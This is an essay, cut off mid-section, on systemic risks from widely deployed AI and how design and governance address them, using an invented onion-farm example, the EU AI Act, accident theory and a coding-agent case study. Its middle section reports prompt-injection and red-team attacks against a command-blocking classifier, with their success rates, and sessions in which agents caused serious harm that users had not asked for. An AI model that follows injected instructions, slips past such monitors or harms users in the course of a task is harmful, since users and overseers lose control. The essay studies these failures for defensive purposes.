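# Systemic risks from widely deployed machine intelligence: what design can fix and what governance adds

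## What systemic risk from machine intelligence is

Systemic risk from machine intelligence is the risk of harm that arises from, and can spread through, connections among many systems and the people, markets and ecosystems around them. This harm can occur even when no individual system is faulty. Machine intelligence, more commonly called artificial intelligence (AI), is software that learns from data to predict, decide or act. The idea of systemic risk comes from finance, where economists studied how one bank's failure could bring down others, and is now also used in AI research and European law.

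An invented district of 100 farms shows how this can happen. Each farm has one field and uses software that recommends whichever crop would have earned one extra grower the most last season. Barley always earns 100 a field because a world market sets its price. Onions sell locally, so if n farms grow them, each earns 200 − 2n. Last season, before the farms had the software, 30 of them grew onions and earned 140 each. Every program now recommends onions, and the advice is sound for any single farm, because a barley grower who switched alone would have earned 138 instead of 100. But all 100 farms follow the advice, and onions earn nothing. Next season every program recommends barley, and local shops run out of onions. A lone onion grower would have earned 198 that season, so every program then recommends onions again. The district earned 11,200 in the season before the software arrived, and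 its earnings now alternate between 0 and 10,000.

An inspector who took any of these programs apart would find no bug. Each one does what its specification requires.

### Emergence, feedback and cascades

The swing in the district's income is emergent, meaning it is a property of the whole that nobody can find by examining the parts one at a time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, distinguishes a micro-level, where the components act, from a macro-level, where the behaviour of the whole appears. According to the study, good behaviour at the micro-level does not always produce good behaviour at the macro-level, and the same holds for bad behaviour. An assessor therefore has to judge effects at the level of the whole system, against that system's purpose.

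In the typology that Darius and colleagues borrow from Fromm, the simplest example of emergence is a mechanical watch. Its gears together show the time, and a maker can specify and test each gear in advance. This gets harder when the whole also affects its parts through a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the world that supplies its next input. Feedback can reinforce a change or inhibit it. A mixture of both usually settles into a balance, while feedback of only one kind tends to be unstable. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, each round of fission releases neutrons that cause more fission. The onion market has only inhibiting feedback. High prices lead farms to grow more onions, which brings prices down, but all the farms respond at once and a season late, so they overshoot every time.

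Systems with many feedback loops at once are higher in the typology. One example is a social media platform, with its rival groups of users, its recommendation software and its owner's politics. Darius and colleagues also write that emergence always needs feedback. This fits systems whose parts react to the whole, but it is hard to reconcile with their own example of a watch.

A cascade is a failure that spreads from one part of a connected system to others. For example, onion growers who earned nothing miss their loan payments, the local bank stops lending, and the machinery dealer closes, which hurts farms that grow other crops. Connection can also make many failures at once more likely. If ten firms each have a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent, all ten fail in the same year about once in ten billion years. If a single cause makes them all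 fail together, that happens about once in ten years, even though the risk to each firm is the same.

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for failures that complex, tightly connected systems produce without any unusual mistake or attack. How far such a failure spreads depends on the domain. Darius and colleagues write that a coordinated computer virus in a power network can cause an almost instant blackout, while a gas network hit by one still has gas in its pipes. Lessons from one sector, including finance, therefore need checking before anyone applies them to another.

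### Where the question came from

Victor Galaz of the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics in Stockholm and fourteen co-authors applied these ideas to farming, forestry and fisheries. Their discussion paper, *Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021), mapped 339 companies and described five areas of risk. The journal version, *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021), published that September, changed the term to "artificial intelligence", raised the count to 1,114 companies and dropped one area of risk, misinformation about climate and the environment.

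The companies came from Crunchbase, a commercial database of technology firms and investors. Seth Baum, a co-author, gives the totals in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the article, *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*. Investors put 8.5 billion dollars into the three sectors between 2007 and 2020, mostly into agriculture. The United States had by far the most companies, but China had almost three and a half times as much investment. These figures show where the technology is spreading but do not measure risk, because they contain nothing about how farms depend on one another, and the company count includes makers of sensors and robots as well as firms that sell AI analysis.

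The article's four areas of risk are rather different in kind.

- **Algorithmic bias and allocative harm.** An allocative harm occurs when a system leaves some group with less of a resource or an opportunity. Software trained on large, data-rich farms may give bad advice to a smallholder. In the discussion paper, the authors cite forest-carbon models that developers built for Australia and others then transferred to Indonesia, where they caused controversy. Users can also misread a sound tool: many farmers have used precision equipment to apply more nitrogen fertiliser, not less.
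- **Unequal access and benefits.** Large farms can spread the fixed cost of automation over many acres. Small-scale fisheries employ some 37 million people and small forestry enterprises another 41 million, and Galaz and colleagues expect that these workers may face similar disadvantages. Equal access would not settle the matter either, because equipment suppliers that collect farm data could use it to lock farmers into poor contracts.
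- **Cascading failures and external disruptions.** Connected farms rely on wireless networks, remote storage and real-time data, and each link can fail or come under attack. In June 2021 a ransomware attack forced numerous meat plants in the United States to shut.
- **Efficiency against resilience.** Resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and keep working. Software that maximises the yield of a few crops may wear that capacity down.

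Cascades fit the definition of systemic risk most directly. A biased recommendation to one smallholder is a local fault that a better data set might fix. It becomes systemic when thousands of farms rely on the same model, or when its errors affect what other farms plant and what banks will lend. Galaz and colleagues do not clearly separate local faults from systemic ones, and much of the later disagreement over definitions is about where to draw that line.

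They also asked whether existing ideas of "responsible AI" covered such risks. They counted keywords in 186 public documents in which governments, companies and international organisations set out principles for AI. Words for the core ethical principles, such as fairness, accountability and transparency, appeared far more often than words for climate, environment and sustainability. The count is, as they say, a "rough and imperfect metric", because word frequency shows what a document's writers emphasise but not what they commit anyone to do. The gap was still wide enough to support their modest conclusion that the discussion leaned heavily towards social concerns.

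They also describe many of the risks as "tentative" and hard to quantify. Because the uses were so new, they could not tell how far the risks were intrinsic to AI rather than "pacing problems", which arise when a technology moves into new settings faster than rules and habits can adjust. That uncertainty is one reason they favour adaptive rules and a mix of public and private bodies over a single regulator. The distinction also matters for design, because pacing problems may shrink as institutions catch up, while intrinsic risks will remain.

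### What counts as systemic

Galaz and colleagues define systemic risks as those that evolve from networked interactions in complex systems. In their discussion paper, they add that the resulting disruptions spread by contagion. This definition is close to older ones. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, collected definitions from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, most of which emphasize connections within a system. George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, writing about banking in 2003, contrasted breakdowns of an entire system with breakdowns of individual parts. Steven Schwarcz described one event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Dirk Helbing considered a risk systemic when failures are interdependent, not merely numerous.

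The European Union's AI Act of 2024 starts from somewhere else, the individual model. Point 65 of its list of definitions, online as the European Commission's *Article 3*, has several parts:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". General-purpose models are those that can perform many different tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced such models can do.
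- It must have "a significant impact on the Union market".
- That impact must come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on society as a whole, fundamental rights, public security, safety or public health.
- It must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the line of firms that runs from a model's developer to the businesses that build products on it.

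The European Union's July 2026 amendments to the Act revised the entry for "safety component" and added two entries on company size, but did not change this definition.

The last part of the definition keeps something of the older idea, since a risk that travels down a value chain spreads through connections. The first part narrows that idea a good deal. The onion programs would fall outside the definition however much damage they did together, because none of them is a general-purpose model, let alone one of the most advanced. Hacker and colleagues object to this narrowing because finance researchers study interaction effects, while the Act is concerned with the properties of single components. They also object that when a stronger model appears, an older one may stop counting as systemically risky even though nothing about it or its use has changed. They prefer the Digital Services Act,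 the Union's law on online platforms, which lists kinds of systemic risk that the largest platforms must assess and gives no single definition.

They propose four criteria of their own for systemic risk: the scale of expected damage, collective harm that goes beyond the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures spread unpredictably. They also distinguish four levels at which such risk can appear.

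1. A single model fails, and because many services depend on it they all fail too.
2. Several models fail together, for instance because their developers used similar data.
3. A model sits inside a large platform, whose recommendation software amplifies its output.
4. A public or financial institution builds a model into its decisions, as when police use past records to decide where to patrol.

The onion farms belong to the second level. The scheme is useful because it shows where the connection lies in each case, which suggests where someone might cut or weaken it. The criteria are less precise. Hacker and colleagues find that discrimination, false statements by chatbots and environmental damage can all qualify as systemic risks, but they give no rule for how many criteria a risk must meet or how strongly.

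For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) searched three academic databases, screened 1,781 documents and kept 86. From these they identified 13 categories of systemic risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also identified 50 sources that contribute to these risks, including knowledge gaps created by complexity, harms that people find hard to perceive, unclear responsibility, and the speed at which AI systems operate.

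Uuk and colleagues adopt the AI Act's definition but work with a simpler version, in which a systemic risk is a large-scale threat to a whole society or economy. They acknowledge that finance uses the term differently. The difference is considerable, because a single rogue system that did enormous damage would belong in their "control" category even if no network of ordinary systems were involved. The numbers 13 and 50 don't measure how much danger there is, since the review is descriptive and they did not judge whether any of the risks is plausible. Their first version also rests on a rapid reading of the papers, with fuller coding still to come.

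A risk may be systemic because it is large or because it spreads through connections, and the two often go together. Connection is the more useful test when asking what better design can achieve, because a large harm with one source can in principle be repaired at that source, while a harm that arises between systems may have no single place to repair.

### Accident, misuse and structure

People who write about AI have often divided its risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses a system unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out a third kind, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's circumstances in ways that push even careful and well-meaning people towards harmful choices.

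Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railway as a historical example. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking train timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe note, historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it.

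The three perspectives differ most in the remedies they suggest. Seeing a harm as an accident suggests more careful engineering, and seeing it as misuse suggests stopping or deterring the culprit. Both views assume that one actor could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. From a structural perspective, the level of risk often stays about the same whatever any one actor does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which event set off the slide. In the onion district, for example, if one farmer ignores the software and plants barley, that farmer earns 100, and the other 99 earn 2 each.

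Real cases rarely fit a single category. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person, and early commentators blamed its vision system, which would have made the crash simply an accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. The car already had a design fix, meaning a change to a system or its interface that is supposed to make it safe, but the engineers' incentives led them to disable it.

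In their discussion paper, Galaz and colleagues repeated the claim that technical solutions alone cannot mitigate the emerging risks of machine intelligence, even when they include human-centred design, which builds systems around the needs, understanding and control of the people who use them. They supported it with only a 2019 article about discrimination, and the sentence is missing from the journal version. The claim has not been shown to hold in general, and the onion farms suggest that it is partly wrong. If every program tossed a coin for each client and recommended onions only on heads, about 50 farms would grow them, onions and barley would both earn about 100, and the swings would stop. This fix requires only a design change and would cost little. But if only one vendor, with ten clients, adopts it while the other 90 farms go on as before, about 95 farms grow onions and earn 10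 each. The fix works if nearly every vendor adopts it, which no vendor can bring about alone.

Vendors could agree on it, a law could require it, or an onion buyer could contract for a fixed number of fields. These are all forms of governance, meaning the rules, institutions and routines a society uses to steer how people build and use a technology, and they can fail too. For each kind of systemic risk, we therefore ask whether developers can remove it by changing the system itself, or whether it would persist even if every system were well made.

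## What technical safety features and human-centred design can reach

Technical safety features change what software does, while human-centred design works through the people who use it. In its fuller forms, human-centred design also gives the people affected by a system a say in its purpose.

| Design fix | Input | What it changes | Harm it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Examples or ratings of good and bad answers | The model, which then refuses some requests and resists manipulation | Harmful answers, hijacking by hostile text |
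| Filter | Each request, answer or command | Whether that item goes through | Single dangerous outputs or actions |
| Pre-release testing | Attacks and hard cases that testers devise | What developers know, and so what they repair or hold back | Faults that testers think to look for |
| Fallback mode | A sign of trouble, such as repeated errors | The way of working, which becomes slower or simpler | Errors that would otherwise continue |
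| Access limit | A list of the files, networks and powers a task needs | What the system can reach | The size of the damage when other fixes fail |
| Understandable interface | The system's output, with reasons or confidence levels | What the user knows when deciding | Misplaced trust |
| User control | The user's settings and commands | How far the system acts alone | Actions the user did not want |
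| Participation | Knowledge and objections from people the system affects | The goal and the data that developers choose | A system that does the wrong job well |
| Human approval | A proposed action and a person's judgement of it | Whether the action goes ahead | Errors a person can recognise in time |

### A coding agent as a test case

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has most of these features, and the company has published figures on several of them. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions instead of only answering questions. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, so a bad decision can delete a database or publish a secret.

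At first, Claude Code asked the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Users could avoid the prompts by running the agent in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach, but they then had to configure each new capability. They could also turn the prompts off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

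Anthropic then added a filter called auto mode. A classifier, software that sorts commands into safe and risky ones, checks each command and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this filter with human approval in an experiment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

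Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in a mock environment with no code of their own to lose. The commands were also blatant, so the filter may do less well on subtle ones. Even so, these problems would have to skew the results a great deal to account for a gap of 75 percentage points. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the filter missed, so using both checks would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Six catches are weak evidence, but they suggest that people tended to miss the same commands as the filter, in which case a second check adds little.

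Testing improved the filter further. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then strengthened the filter, mostly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and Apollo tried again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%, but the new version missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught.

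The evidence on safety training comes from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 such attacks ten times each. With filters off, 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of that difference probably comes from how the companies trained the models, since no filter was running. With filters on, the rates were zero and 5.83%, though OpenAI released a new version of its filter shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

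Anthropic gives no separate figures for its access limits or its fallback mode. Auto mode never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do so must leave the mode or run the command personally. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user instead. The most doubtful cases therefore depend on user approval, which did worse in the experiment, although users may give a rare prompt more attention than the fiftieth of the day.

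Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Together, these results are good evidence that technical features can greatly reduce the harm from one agent on one computer.

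### Interfaces, feedback and participation

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single commands but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Reviewing a plan gives users one larger decision instead of many small ones, and they seem to think harder about it. The rejection rate measures only engagement, since many users may have rejected a plan because they disliked the approach, not because it was dangerous.

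Accuracy is a firmer test of whether people and AI work well together. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. They reported differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

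The average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better (−0.54). Two experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, which used the same design, show this pattern. In one, people sorted photographs of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the other, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, human checking is least useful on the tasks where AI is strongest. The number of such tasks has grown since 2023.

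Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference. This may reflect how the experiments were run, according to a newer analysis of the same 74 papers by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment lasted one session, had no practice round and never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g of 0.30, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48). When people got explanations without feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.11).

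This is the most encouraging recent result for human-centred design, but it is tentative because none of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback and the favourable figure rests on 24 measurements. Berger and colleagues also note that people learn from feedback when it is accurate and prompt. Safety work often cannot provide such feedback. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan showed cancer, and someone who approves an agent's commands may never learn that one of them caused gradual damage.

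Participation is harder to measure, because it works by changing what developers set out to build. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a US healthcare system that selected patients for extra care by using their past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias and still missed this. Patients who had gone without treatment could have told them that low costs do not always mean good health.

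### The case that safety belongs to the whole system

These tests cover only harms that a single system does to the people it serves. Engineers who study accidents have long argued that safety depends on more than the quality of the parts. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology puts this strongly: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." On this account safety is emergent, like the swings in the onion district's income, so an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification.

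One of Leveson's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The loading ramp did not suit the ship, so the crew had filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin after cleaning the car deck. The first officer, who normally stayed to check, had gone to the wheelhouse early to keep to the schedule, as officers commonly did. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. The car deck had no dividers, so the water ran to one side as the ship turned. A sister ship had earlier crossed from Dover with its doors open and arrived safely. The people who planned the harbour, the ship, the cargo and the timetable had each made reasonable decisions given what they knew, but none of them could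 tell how those decisions would combine.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of how the process works and a way to observe its state. The captain could not observe the doors, so his model of the ship was wrong. In the district of onion and barley farms, nobody meets all four conditions. Each program's goal is one client's income, and it can influence only one field. It has no model of the other programs and no information about what they are about to recommend. Making each program more accurate would not change any of this.

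Charles Perrow reached a similar view from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His theory of normal accidents rests on two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US government patient safety site, a system is complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will lead to. It is tightly coupled when its processes depend on time, so that a step, once begun, has to run its course. Complexity makes small failures combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling leaves no time to stop them from spreading.

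Normal accident theory covers fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term "normal accident" for cases in which everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Fukushima's owner admitted in 2012 that it had known about the earthquake and tsunami dangers and chosen to ignore them. Perrow says much the same of the 2008 financial crisis, which many people had warned about while firms were making too much money to listen. Complexity and coupling made these disasters worse but did not cause them.

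Perrow's remedies include design, although his theory holds that more care cannot prevent a normal accident. He recommends building systems from modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the next, and abandoning systems that cannot be made modular and could cause a catastrophe. His 1984 book treats air traffic control as a success, because better organisation and technical changes together made it less complex and less tightly coupled. Modularity is a design fix, but it depends on how a system's many parts are arranged, which usually no single maker controls.

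The best-known version of the argument in AI is about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures someone to a harmful website. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the website, which the model that writes the email never receives. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Defences should therefore lie mostly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of known bad addresses.

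Narayanan and Kapoor apply this claim mainly to misuse and say it holds less strongly for accidents. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they still see some use in training and testing models. Cullen O'Keefe replied in May 2024, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that the skill is in choosing the right place for each.

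The newer evidence on filters supports O'Keefe's position, because developers can supply some of the missing context. Sending code to a repository may be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public, and Anthropic's filter now checks which it is before the command runs. This works because the user wants the filter to have this information. The argument still holds for deliberate misuse, because a fraudster who asks for a polite email about a deadline will hide the website.

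### What the argument establishes

Engineers cannot certify that a system is safe by testing its parts. Kroll and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that a model's scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment are necessary but not enough, because each describes a component under assumed conditions. In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI accept this point for wide deployment in particular. They still want developers to test models and limit dangerous abilities, but with other measures added.

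The remedy can still be a design change. With a light in the wheelhouse, the captain of the Herald would have seen that the doors were open. The light would have cost very little, and it is the sort of understandable interface that human-centred designers recommend. Studying the whole system shows where such a fix is missing.

Leveson's account of the DC-10 airliner shows that a manufacturer can leave a known technical fix unused until a regulator requires it. In 1972 a cargo door opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The pilot landed safely. Federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers recommended design changes, but the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler and settled for a device to stop handlers from forcing the door. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines plane near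 Paris, and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator then ordered modifications to every DC-10, which removed the hazard. Engineers had known of the solution for almost two years.

Governance is not guaranteed to work either, because committees and regulators are also parts of the system. NASA held formal reviews before each space shuttle launch, yet in 1986 it approved Challenger's launch despite engineers' worries about seals in cold weather. Boeing, under business pressure, persuaded regulators that a new subsystem for the 737 MAX was safe by arguing that it had worked in a military plane, although the two versions differed in important ways. Kroll and colleagues warn that auditing AI models can turn into a ritual if nobody checks whether the audits reduce harm. People also adapt to new safeguards. Leveson cites the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who found over many years in nuclear safety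 that people often responded to local improvements by changing their behaviour in unpredicted ways that cancelled the gain.

### Human oversight at scale

Laws and companies often rely on a person who can check, correct or stop what a system does, and the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Doubts about this oversight predate today's AI agents. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an official sign the computer's answer. Others tell officials to use their own discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

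Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong. American judges overrode risk-scoring software quite often, but frequently to detain defendants it had recommended for release. Black defendants often fared worse than white defendants with the same score. One exception was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their software's errors.

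Human oversight that does not work can be worse than none if it leads an agency to adopt bad software. Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score for sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it must be good enough to justify those changes. Under what Green calls institutional oversight, agencies would have to justify any such software in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. People would still judge the software, but once and with time to think, instead of thousands of times in a hurry.

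Agents have increased the time pressure on human reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can review. This can go unnoticed for a long time before anything breaks. Yet companies still depend heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed a fault.

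Overseeing AI may also make people worse at overseeing it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues collect signs that this is now happening with AI, including weaker critical thinking among heavy users and programmers who feel distant from the code they are supposed to review. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence consists of personal accounts or early studies. Still, the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits their argument about attention. The decline took place within single sessions, so it shows fatigue or habit, not a lasting loss of skill.

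Designers have several ways to respond. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists some for automation bias:

- The reviewer makes a judgement before seeing the machine's.
- The system shows a range instead of a single figure.
- The reviewer gives a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing.
- Managers keep the workload low enough for people to think.
- Someone audits a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping.

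Only some of these are matters of interface design, and the others need a manager who will pay for slower work. Mitchell and colleagues divide the task similarly. They ask developers to build in pauses and displays that help users keep track of what an agent is doing, and they ask the organisations that deploy agents to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and let them keep practising the underlying skill.

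Another response is to ask people for approval less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), large agent platforms are moving from approval of every action to graduated autonomy, in which the amount of human checking depends on the task's length and stakes. Microsoft, for example, has argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. How much human review this avoids depends on how well a system can identify its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

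Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expect that manual oversight may fail across very many interacting systems and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its own risks. Anthropic's results suggest the same for clearly dangerous commands. But if a filter handles nearly everything, the people who review the rest get even less practice, and any gap in the filter affects every user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, which seems sensible, provided that these reviews are few and the reviewers know the work.

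### Maven and the school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 also raised these questions. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of November 26.

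Palantir said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

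Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot say how much the AI contributed. Armies hit the wrong buildings because of outdated intelligence long before they had such software. The pace of targeting is also inconclusive. At a thousand targets in a day, a single reviewer would have had only 86 seconds for each, but a hundred reviewers working around the clock could have spent more than two hours on each. The published accounts omit the number of reviewers and what they saw.

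The defences don't settle what went wrong either. Palantir could be right that its software worked as intended, because the school could have been on the list after someone fed the software an old record. Amodei's statement that a human decides could be true even if that person had no good way to tell that the record was old. Each reported cause would need a different remedy. Designers could address old data by making the display show the age of every piece of intelligence, or by having the software block proposed targets whose data is older than some limit. If officers received warnings and ignored them, the remedy is in the chain of command. If commanders set a pace that left no time for doubt, a better display would have helped little.

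### How much design already includes

One good reason not to set design against governance is that human-centred AI can include both. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and a leading advocate of the approach, has always applied it to organisations and industries as well as interfaces. His *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice* (2020) makes fifteen recommendations at these three levels. Engineering teams should keep audit trails, test for bias and build explainable interfaces. Organisations should create a culture of safety, with committed leaders, open reporting of failures and near misses, and internal review boards. The industry should have independent oversight, including government regulation, outside auditors and insurers who pay when AI fails.

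On this view, when Galaz and colleagues repeated in their discussion paper that technical solutions are not enough even with human-centred design, they were criticising a narrower version of human-centred design than its best-known advocate holds. The objection is fair, and several of the cases above support it. The DC-10 needed a new door and a regulator to order it, and remedies for automation bias need both a suitable interface and action by managers. Much of the apparent disagreement is about the level at which someone should act.

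Giving human-centred design this wider meaning does not make the upper levels easier to achieve. An engineer can add an indicator light this week, but cannot create an insurance market or an independent auditor. Shneiderman's levels also do not automatically reveal faults that arise across vendors. A careful team could build the onion software, a firm with an excellent safety culture could sell it, and an independent auditor could examine that firm and rightly find nothing wrong. To find the fault, the auditor would need to see what every other vendor was recommending in the same season.

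## Shared models and failures that happen together

The onion programs came from several vendors but gave the same advice. Identical answers are even more likely when many users rely on a single system. Researchers call this reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the planting of one crop over a wide area. The term also covers reliance on very similar models, or on the same data or suppliers.

### Ten lenders and one model

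Suppose ten lenders each use software that rejects 5% of creditworthy applicants. If each lender has its own model and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given creditworthy applicant is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten share a model, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all, so the chance is 5%.

Sharing a model concentrates the same number of mistakes on fewer people. If 100,000 creditworthy people apply to all ten lenders, they receive about 50,000 wrong rejections whether or not the lenders share a model. With separate models, these rejections fall on about 40,000 people, who can all borrow from another lender. With a shared model, they fall on 5,000 people, who can't borrow because all ten lenders reject them.

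Cutting the shared model's error rate to 1% helps, reducing the wrong rejections to 10,000, but it still shuts out 1,000 people. Separate models, each with a 5% error rate, would almost certainly have shut out nobody.

Most real cases lie somewhere between full independence and a single model. Let N users each fail with probability p, and let r be the correlation between any two users' failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two always fail together. The number of failures then has a variance of

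Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The variance in the number of failures is the sum of p(1 − p) for each user, where p is the failure rate, plus the contribution from the correlation r between each user's failures and those of the other N − 1 users. With 100 users and a failure rate of 1%, the expected number of failures is 1, whatever the correlation. If r = 0, the variance is 0.99 and the standard deviation is about 1, so there are only three or four failures even on a bad day. If r = 0.5, the variance is about 50 and the standard deviation is about 7.

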